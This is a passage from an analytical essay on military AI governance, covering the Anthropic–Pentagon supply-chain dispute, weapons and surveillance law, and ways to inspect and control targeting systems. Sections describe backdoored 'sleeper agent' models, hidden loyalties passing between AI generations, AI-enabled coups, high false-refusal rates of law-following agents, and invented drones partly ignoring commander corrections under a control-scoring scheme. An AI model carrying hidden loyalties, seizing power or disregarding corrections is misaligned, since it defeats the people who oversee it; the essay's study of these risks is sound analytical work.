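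On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either blacklist it as a danger to national security, by designating it a supply-chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

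Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that each designation had to be challenged in a different court.

### Two laws, two rulings

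| | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Section 4713, from the 2018 supply-chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do to the product | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
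| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". During the lawsuit the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

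The central question in the D.C. Circuit case was whether openly training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority held that training Claude not to do certain things, which Anthropic acknowledges doing, counts as manipulating it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the judges took "manipulate" in its broad sense, to "arrange, operate, or control", and such training controls what the product does. On this reading, a carmaker that openly fits a speed limiter manipulates the car. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the majority rejected the argument that the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to people with bad motives. The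 Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

The majority then had to connect training with the two excluded uses, which appeared only in the contract. It reasoned that a company able to train a model to refuse requests could also train it to enforce a contractual limit, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in military hands. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied on Anthropic's control of training, on possible updates, and on earlier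 cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases. One such case in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model.

The fear is plausible for future models, but the Pentagon could test each one before deploying it. Tests might miss a rare refusal, though they might equally miss one in a competitor's model. Katsas and Rao raised the unpredictability of AI models at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but that concern applies to every large language model.

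Nearly all commercial developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover most of the industry. The Pentagon must also find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Henderson warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label, and said Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

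The two rulings are compatible because the laws differ, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California result. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the D.C. ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

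### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bar them from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The company said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes would not loosen the limits, but outsiders cannot check this without the full text.

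Even if OpenAI is right, its clause on weapons forbids only what existing rules already forbid, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that went further. OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. In an internal memo cited in the California case, Amodei, who competes with OpenAI, called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". If the layer works, it gives OpenAI more power over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude. The D.C. majority's definition of manipulation seems to cover the layer too, but the Pentagon had agreed to it.

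In April 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Google had agreed to let its models be used for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. The contract reportedly stated that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly also accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems. Because several suppliers are willing to accept such terms, one company's refusal mainly affects whose model the Pentagon uses.

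### The best case for each side

Voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid support for a particular ally, and its owners may have investors or customers abroad. Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. The D.C. majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide which uses to allow, even though it has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the two excluded purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

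This is a strong argument against having to ask a company for permission during an operation, but a weaker one against limits both sides agree on beforehand, since the Pentagon can read them and buy elsewhere. It also does not explain why the government had to bar contractors from using Claude when it could have let its own contract end. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

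Anthropic's best argument is that an action may be legal only because it used to be impossible. US agencies can buy some location and browsing data from commercial brokers without a warrant. If an agency collected one page of these records a day on each of 330 million people, reading them at a minute a page would take nearly 700,000 analysts working eight-hour days. A language model could read them all for $33,000 a day, at 1,000 tokens a page and the price used earlier. Lawmakers who assumed that nobody could read everything had little reason to forbid it, and passing a new law can take years.

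Its argument about weapons is that a developer knows more than its customers about how its model fails, much as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing breaks. That argument no longer applies once the model becomes reliable enough. The argument about surveillance, by contrast, grows stronger as models improve, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is better at watching everyone.

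A supplier is still a poor choice to maintain these limits permanently. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private negotiations, and it could have given up the last two the same way. A statute would bind every supplier and be harder to negotiate away, but Congress would have to pass one.

### Soldiers who refuse and software that obeys

An unlawful order has traditionally needed many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, which helped defeat the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check, because a leader who controls AI systems would need far fewer willing people if those systems can do the work of soldiers and officials.

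Suppose an order to fire on protesters needs 100 people to carry it out, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If machines replace 90 of them, the chance that the other ten all obey is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Soldiers influence one another, so their choices are not actually independent. But copies of a single model are probably far more alike than soldiers are, and if one copy refuses, an operator can rephrase the request and try again.

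Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could openly require military AI to obey him personally. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. Or someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, training it to serve a particular person without its users' knowledge. They warn that if AI systems help build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.

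Nobody has shown publicly that a deployed military model has a hidden loyalty, but experiments make the idea plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A secret password would be a harder trigger to find than a date. Three words in a set order from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 125 trillion possible passwords, so a million random tests would have about a one in 125 million chance of including the right one. Inspectors can do better than guess if they can examine the training data or the model's internal workings.

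The Pentagon's memo against Anthropic also warned of hidden biases and backdoors. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Claude had any, or to show how Anthropic could use one. The general worry is still reasonable, and it applies equally to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

There are good objections to the argument about obedience. Armies still rely on people to fuel, repair and guard their machines, so a takeover with hardly any human help remains hypothetical. Human refusal also often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the authorities imprisoned him and his army went in under other officers. Soldiers also commit atrocities that nobody ordered, out of fear or revenge, which a reliable machine might not. These objections show that human refusal is a weak check, but not that anything would replace it.

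### Software that follows the law

One possible replacement is an AI agent that itself refuses unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents to obey a core set of laws even when their users tell them not to, and that the law could place duties on such agents without giving them rights. The paper considers this design especially important in government, where AI agents might otherwise become perfectly obedient henchmen.

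In practice, most of a model's refusals could be false alarms. Suppose an army's model receives 100,000 requests, of which 10 are unlawful, and it refuses 99% of the unlawful ones and 1% of the lawful ones. It will refuse about 1,010 requests, and only about 10 of those refusals will be correct. If a lawyer spends six minutes reviewing each refused request, the reviews will take about 100 hours in total, which is manageable. But six minutes is too long if the request is to intercept a missile. An enemy could also trigger refusals on purpose, for example by planting false reports that patients are inside a barracks.

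Software that follows the law will also enforce unjust laws. In Iran, it could help the authorities fine women for not covering their hair. A government could also reinterpret its laws to suit an operation, so the model would need a way to check the government's legal interpretation. International law would provide a standard that no single government controls, but people would still dispute what counts as excessive harm.

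Developers would also have to decide how far a refusal may go. A soldier can refuse to fire without sabotaging the gun. A model that acts against its commanders whenever it suspects a crime could do great damage if it is wrong, so it is safer to design it to decline the task and leave a record of the refusal.

The D.C. Circuit ruling makes it risky for a US supplier to decide on its own to train a model to refuse even unlawful orders. Such a model would sometimes refuse an order that the Pentagon considers lawful, and under the majority's definition the supplier would have manipulated the model. The supplier would be safer if the Pentagon specified the refusals in the contract. But the officials who specify them could also order their removal, so the refusals would restrain a leader only if removing them required the consent of people he does not control.

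## What law and policy require of goals, limits, data and authority

Some rules bind even a leader who controls both his officials and their software. Treaties on war and human rights apply to AI as they do to any other tool, and states add their own laws and policies. Most of these rules cover what people do with a system's output rather than what its developers reward it for finding.

The law of armed conflict restricts goals by forbidding deliberate attacks on civilians. Additional Protocol I also forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. This ban might well cover strikes on "power targets" if their purpose was to shock Gaza's residents. The proportionality rule limits the harm an attack may do to civilians, and the duty to verify targets concerns the data used to choose them. But a developer who gives a targeting program one point for every building bombed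 has not attacked anyone by doing so. Arguably, the duty of constant care already applies when an army designs such a program, though no international court has ruled on this.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, though the Pentagon requires legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy.

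Reviewers ask whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a specific treaty bans it, as with blinding lasers. For an autonomous weapon, such as a drone that hunts armed pickups, they would also need to know what the system classifies as an armed pickup, how often it made mistakes in tests and on what terrain, where and for how long it may search, and whether anyone can call it off. A thorough review would therefore cover the weapon's goals, limits, training data and authority. But each state reviews its own weapons, need not publish the result, and answers to no outside inspector.

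Decision-support software can go without such a review. A program that ranks names injures nobody by itself, so a ministry can treat it as an intelligence tool instead of a weapon. The opposing argument is that software supplying much of an army's target list changes how the army fights, which makes it a new means or method of warfare. The article's wording allows both views.

Lawyers may also approve the same software too easily, because they assess the use they expect. If the manual requires an analyst to check every name against separate evidence, the software looks lawful, but the approval means little if officers later spend 20 seconds on each name.

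A change of threshold is even harder for a legal review to cover. Suppose lawyers approve the software from the invented territory at a threshold where 74% of the names on its list are correct. An officer later loosens the threshold, and precision falls to 37%. The Red Cross advises states to review weapons again after a significant modification, but the code is the same, so the officer can say that only a setting has changed. Precision would also fall, to 48%, if the army kept the original threshold but moved the software to a territory where 1% of adults are fighters instead of 3%. A review would catch both changes only if the lawyers had made a minimum precision a condition of approval and someone kept measuring it. Article 36 does not explicitly require either.

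### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within a set time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

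The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if it searches for a type of target, such as a particular model of tank. A missile that an operator sends at a specific formation of tanks is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Supervised defences that protect crewed ships or bases from incoming missiles don't need it either.

The directive is more specific than Article 36 about changes made after approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Reprogramming the drone to hunt vans instead of pickups would probably meet that test. Lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 might not, although it could cause far more mistaken attacks.

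These requirements apply only to weapons, which on the usual reading excludes software that just recommends targets. CSIS thinks the definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on who selects and engages the target, could logically include software that commands munitions. It wants the directive's next version to cover such software explicitly. In July 2026 Just Security called for a narrower update, because people often confuse the directive's categories. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. A comment quoted by Breaking Defense when the directive was released pointed out that it does not ban any particular type of weapon.

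The directive also leaves the objective to the commander. It is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Suppose a weapon kills 18 civilians in a strike. Under the directive, this is a failure if the commander permitted only two civilian deaths, but not if the commander lawfully permitted up to 20.

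The Pentagon is rewriting this text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, which summarised a Washington Post report.

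### American policy and legislation in 2026

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth ordered that contracts include the words "any lawful use". The strategy also aimed to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of public release. The contract language makes the law the main limit on how the models are used, but the 30-day target leaves less time to check whether a use is lawful.

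Trump's June memorandum mostly settles who may set the limits. Officials must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. AI must also be "steerable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to shape a system's behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". The definition does not restrict those objectives, so a system that serves a wrongful goal well still counts as steerable.

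The memorandum bars national security agencies from developing or using American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The surveillance ban adds little where the law already permits the surveillance, as it does with browsing data bought from brokers. The memorandum also gives people no right they could enforce in court.

The new memorandum replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the guidance based on it. That guidance had banned relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. It had also banned intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless readers received a clear warning. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC says the new memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional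 rights. Some safeguards may have returned in a classified annex or a new governance policy, both due within 90 days. The old rule on reports also had limited effect, since it was apparently still in force when the chatbot-written report nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship.

Congress may add requirements. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to be used for nuclear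 targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

The records would show what a system had looked for but would not limit what it may look for. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that would test them. None of this was law in the autumn. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that another part of the draft, which would create a command for autonomous systems, was only in the Senate's version and might not be included in the final act.

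### The weapons-convention talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. Geo News's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries had by then secured the removal of requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", a provision on ethics, and a rule that a person must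 verify a target identified by AI before a strike.

According to RTVI, this took about 15 hours on the last day of a closed session. Each of the two delegations had around ten lawyers, and small delegations could not keep up with the amendments. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to it. If the account is right, the talks removed an explicit limit on authority, the human check, and the wording that would have pressed states to show how a weapon performs in conditions its training data did not cover.

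On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, 163 states voted in favour, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Even with this support, a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige states to agree to a treaty.

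The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states had implemented the existing protocols.

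The main positions were:

- **United States:** It opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and in October had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. Trump had told the UN in September that his country rejected any globalist scheme to control AI.
- **Russia:** It also opposed binding rules. Before the conference it had started a procedural dispute to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there.
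- **China:** It says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. A French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls this calculated ambiguity.
- **Treaty supporters:** The Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count halfway through the conference. In September, Brazil had called for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria for the African countries.
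- **Red Cross:** The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued on the third day, urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. It regretted the missing negotiating mandate and wants two bans, one on weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control and one on weapons that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold further talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. A campaigner quoted in Africanews's *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) called the agreement "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

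Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, as opponents of new rules argue. A drone that attacks civilians is no more lawful for being autonomous. Armies may also fear that a treaty would bind only the states that keep their promises. But existing law leaves each state to decide how much unpredictability to accept and how precisely to define a target before launch. The Red Cross proposal would remove part of that choice. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, so developers could not lawfully build one with the objective of looking for human beings.

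Even that ban would not cover much of the software used in the disputed strikes, because with Lavender and Maven a person still makes the decision, at least formally. An army could replace a banned weapon with software that lists people as targets and an officer who approves the names.

### Surveillance and the security exclusions

Human rights law restricts purpose more directly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits states from arbitrarily interfering with privacy, arbitrarily detaining people, or discriminating by religion or political opinion. This rules out the goal in Xinjiang, however accurate the platform is. But China has signed the covenant without ratifying it, and the covenant gives no international court jurisdiction over the platform.

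The European Court of Human Rights has come close to regulating a system's objective. *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which an agency collects a mass of communications and searches them with selectors such as email addresses or keywords. The court found a violation of the right to privacy, partly because officials, rather than an independent body, authorised the interception, and partly because applications to intercept did not identify the categories of selectors. It also called for prior internal approval of selectors linked to particular people. A state that follows this judgment has to tell an outside authority, at least in broad terms, what its system will look for.

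The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Authorities may not use it to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling, or to infer a person's religion or political opinions from biometric data, with a few exceptions. They may not use it to give people social scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, and normally need prior authorisation.

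The Act does not apply to AI that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on what the software is used for, not who owns it. The Act covers a face-matching program when a city's police force uses it against ordinary crime, but not when an intelligence service uses it only for national security. Officials therefore have a reason to describe a borderline programme as a national security one. China also describes its campaign in Xinjiang as a matter of national security.

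The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has a similar gap. It excludes national defence entirely, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights may therefore be able to examine a system that neither of the newer instruments covers.

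In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, forbids arrests, searches and civil penalties based solely on AI output. An officer who adds a weak second reason may comply with this rule, so it protects people less than it appears to. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the list of prohibited uses. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, and the chief AI officer must document the reasons for it.

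### Propaganda

The law on propaganda concerns what a message calls for. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States has a reservation to this requirement to protect free speech. The Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime. These rules could apply to posts calling for attacks on the Rohingya, but not to most of what a persuasion system produces. Misleading enemy soldiers, for example, is often a lawful ruse of war.

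The AI Act goes further by banning manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that moves political opinions by a few points with false claims may not meet that test, and the Act's exclusions would exempt a purely military propaganda unit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires civilian platforms such as Facebook to state the main parameters that decide which posts people see, and the largest platforms must also assess the risks their ranking systems create. These duties make it easier to challenge a platform's choice to reward angry shares, but they would not make the platform stop.

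### Rules for the goal, but seldom for the score

The rules reach the four inputs very unevenly:

| Rule | Goal or objective | Constraints | Data | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | No attacks on civilians | No excessive harm | Verify targets | No explicit duty of human approval |
| Article 36 review | Whether lawful use is possible | Expected use | If reviewers ask | If reviewers ask |
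| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | Commander's intent | Time, area, risk to non-targets | Monitor inputs | "Appropriate" human judgment |
| June 2026 memorandum | No censorship or unlawful surveillance | Government, not suppliers, has control | Testing | Chain of command |
| Senate draft | No specific limit | Means to intervene | Keep target-selection records | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons |
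| Human rights law | Legitimate aim, no discrimination | Necessity and proportionality | Limits on collection | Safeguards against arbitrary use |
| EU AI Act (not military or national security) | Some purposes banned | Conditions on live face recognition | No indiscriminate face scraping | Prior authorisation for live face recognition |

Nearly everything in the second column concerns the human purpose. An army can have a lawful purpose, such as finding enemy fighters, and still reward its software for the number of names it produces. No rule in the table specifies how heavily developers must penalise a false positive compared with a missed fighter, or sets the score above which a name goes on the list.

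A single legal threshold would make little sense, because the same score can be right nine times in ten in one place and half the time in another. Lawmakers could require officials to record what the software maximises, how it weighs different errors and who may change the threshold. The European Court of Human Rights already expects states to identify categories of selectors, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to state how they rank posts. The rules in the table impose no comparable duty for software that ranks people for attack.

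## How the four inputs could be inspected and controlled

A record of a targeting program's objective and thresholds would fit on a few pages. It is harder to ensure that the record is accurate and that someone outside the unit reads it. Each of the four inputs also needs its own check, since even a perfect log of thresholds does not prevent errors caused by an outdated database.

### Objectives

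The office that buys a system could write its specification before signing the contract. For the drone tool, this would give the goal (protecting convoys), the proxy (armed pickups), how correct and wrong marks are scored, and the known cases where goal and proxy diverge, such as friendly militias. It should also record any target quota, since quotas push thresholds down. Writing the specification might take a few weeks of staff time. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, suggest a similar document, called a system card, for the stage when a military decides a system's purpose. According to Just Security, lethality and a narrow idea of effectiveness have become the default aims of military AI.

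To find unwanted ways of scoring well, testers need a second measure that the developers did not train the system on. Suppose the developers reward the system only for the number of armed trucks it finds. In a test, the old version marks 100 vehicles, 80 of which are armed trucks, and the new version marks 200, of which 110 are. Testers who looked only at the score would approve the update, because the score rises from 80 to 110. They would miss that precision, the share of marked vehicles that are armed trucks, falls from 80% to 55%.

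Testers should also try to fool the system. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past software trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the software missed them all. The test cost almost nothing and showed that the software had learned to recognise a much narrower category than "Marine". Someone other than the developer should run such tests, because the developer wants the system to pass.

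Lawmakers have started to discuss what standard a system should meet in testing. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six US Senate bills. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that a system makes errors no more often than trained operators do. If the operators' error rate is 1%, testers need 299 cases in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the system's rate is lower. At half an hour per case, that takes about 150 hours.

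### Constraints

A named commander could sign every threshold and civilian casualty allowance, and the software could require those signatures before running. A log would record the old and new values for each change, along with the time, the reason and an expiry date. Signing takes minutes, but the useful part is checking what the change did, which takes longer.

If staff in the invented territory had used separate evidence to check a random 100 of the names that the looser threshold added, they would have found about four fighters. The check would take 50 hours at half an hour a name, and an inspector could insist on it before the new threshold took effect.

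Wolf proposes precautions of this kind that do not depend on the officer who approves each target. The first is to measure the share of people flagged by a system who are flagged wrongly. An army can then work out what any further precaution would achieve. On a list of 1,000 names, halving the errors spares 100 people if 20% of the names are wrong, but only five if 1% are. Wolf reads the legal duty to do everything "feasible" as requiring a precaution when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, so the law might require a day's delay to halve the errors in the first case but not in the second.

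A strict threshold can also miss many fighters. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who match every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters match every sign, so a commander has a real reason to loosen the threshold. The weakness of Wolf's test is that the army estimates both the benefit and the harm, and has to compare lives with military advantage, as it does when choosing λ. A signed log would let someone else check the estimates, but it would not restrain a commander who is willing to sign for 20 civilian deaths.

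### Data

Every record of a site could include the date it was last confirmed, the image or report that supports it, and any conflicting remark in another database. The software would then keep a site off the target list if its record was too old or a conflict was unresolved. At Minab, either rule could have stopped the strike, provided someone had linked the analyst's 2019 remark to the official database.

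Keeping site records up to date mostly takes analysts' time. Suppose an army has 10,000 sites on file, 1% of them change their use each year, and each check takes an hour. Checking every site once a year would take about six full-time analysts and leave about 50 records out of date at any moment. One analyst could check each site every seven years, which would leave about 340 out of date.

A recent date on a record can be misleading if an analyst clicked "confirmed" without looking. Several people had also viewed the Minab building without updating its entry. Attaching the image to each confirmation makes an unchecked confirmation easier to catch. Tracing records to their origin also shows when two reports depend on the same source. If the report on the Chinese ship had carried a label naming the chatbot, officials might have questioned it before they sent armed personnel.

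For training data, the developer could list where the footage was shot, in which season, and who labelled it. A second team could then relabel a sample without seeing the first team's labels.

### Authority

A register could list what each system may do alone, what it may do after approval and what it may never do. Engineers would enforce these limits through passwords and network access. An office outside the unit using the system would keep the register, because uses tend to spread. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and give the example of Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video before operators adapted it for targeting. If each entry had covered only one use and expired after a year, targeting would have needed a new review.

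None of the six Senate bills sets a minimum review time. Several refer to "appropriate" human judgment, which a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft calls a loophole because the word is undefined. Setting a minimum in minutes would close the loophole and also show how many staff a campaign needs.

However, reviewers can let the time pass without reading the file. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). A better check is to slip files with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using false images of weapons. An army would need a reliable way to stop the test files from reaching a weapon.

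The power to suspend a system should belong to someone whose career does not depend on the number of targets. Otherwise, the person best placed to notice a falling standard would risk their career by acting on it.

### One score for human control

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measuring control over military AI agents while they operate. Six measures run from 0 to 1:

- whether the agent interprets orders as the operator meant them
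- how much it changes its behaviour when corrected
- how closely its beliefs match the operator's
- how much of its budget for irreversible actions is left
- how recently it briefed the operator
- what share of a swarm still responds and behaves as ordered

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six measures. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Any score below 0.6 leads to a mandatory review. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they fall back on a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. Developers build the measures, procurement agencies test them, commanders watch them, national regulators audit them, and international bodies receive anonymised reports of incidents.

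Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and an enemy feeds them false sensor data. Three drones form the false belief that a target is present. When the commander tells them to ignore it, one shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, the system restricts the drones, and the commander resets that drone's beliefs.

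The scores depend heavily on settings that nobody has tested. The drone's response to correction scores 0.67, which implies that the designers expected it to carry out only 60% of the order. At other points in the example, the figures imply an expected response of 100%, which would have given this drone 0.4. The alert for ignored corrections sounds below 0.6, so under the lower expectation a drone could disregard most of an order without setting it off. The overall score fell to 0.58 because of the gap in beliefs. It recovers to 0.86 at the end, although 12 minutes earlier the drones had only 0.71 of their irreversibility budget left. This is possible only if the commander topped up the budget, which the example does not mention.

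Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that the system could overload operators. If each of the eight drones sent its own summary every 15 minutes, the operator would get 32 an hour, which would take 64 minutes to read at two minutes each. An enemy could also fake signs of lost control to make the drones stop working.

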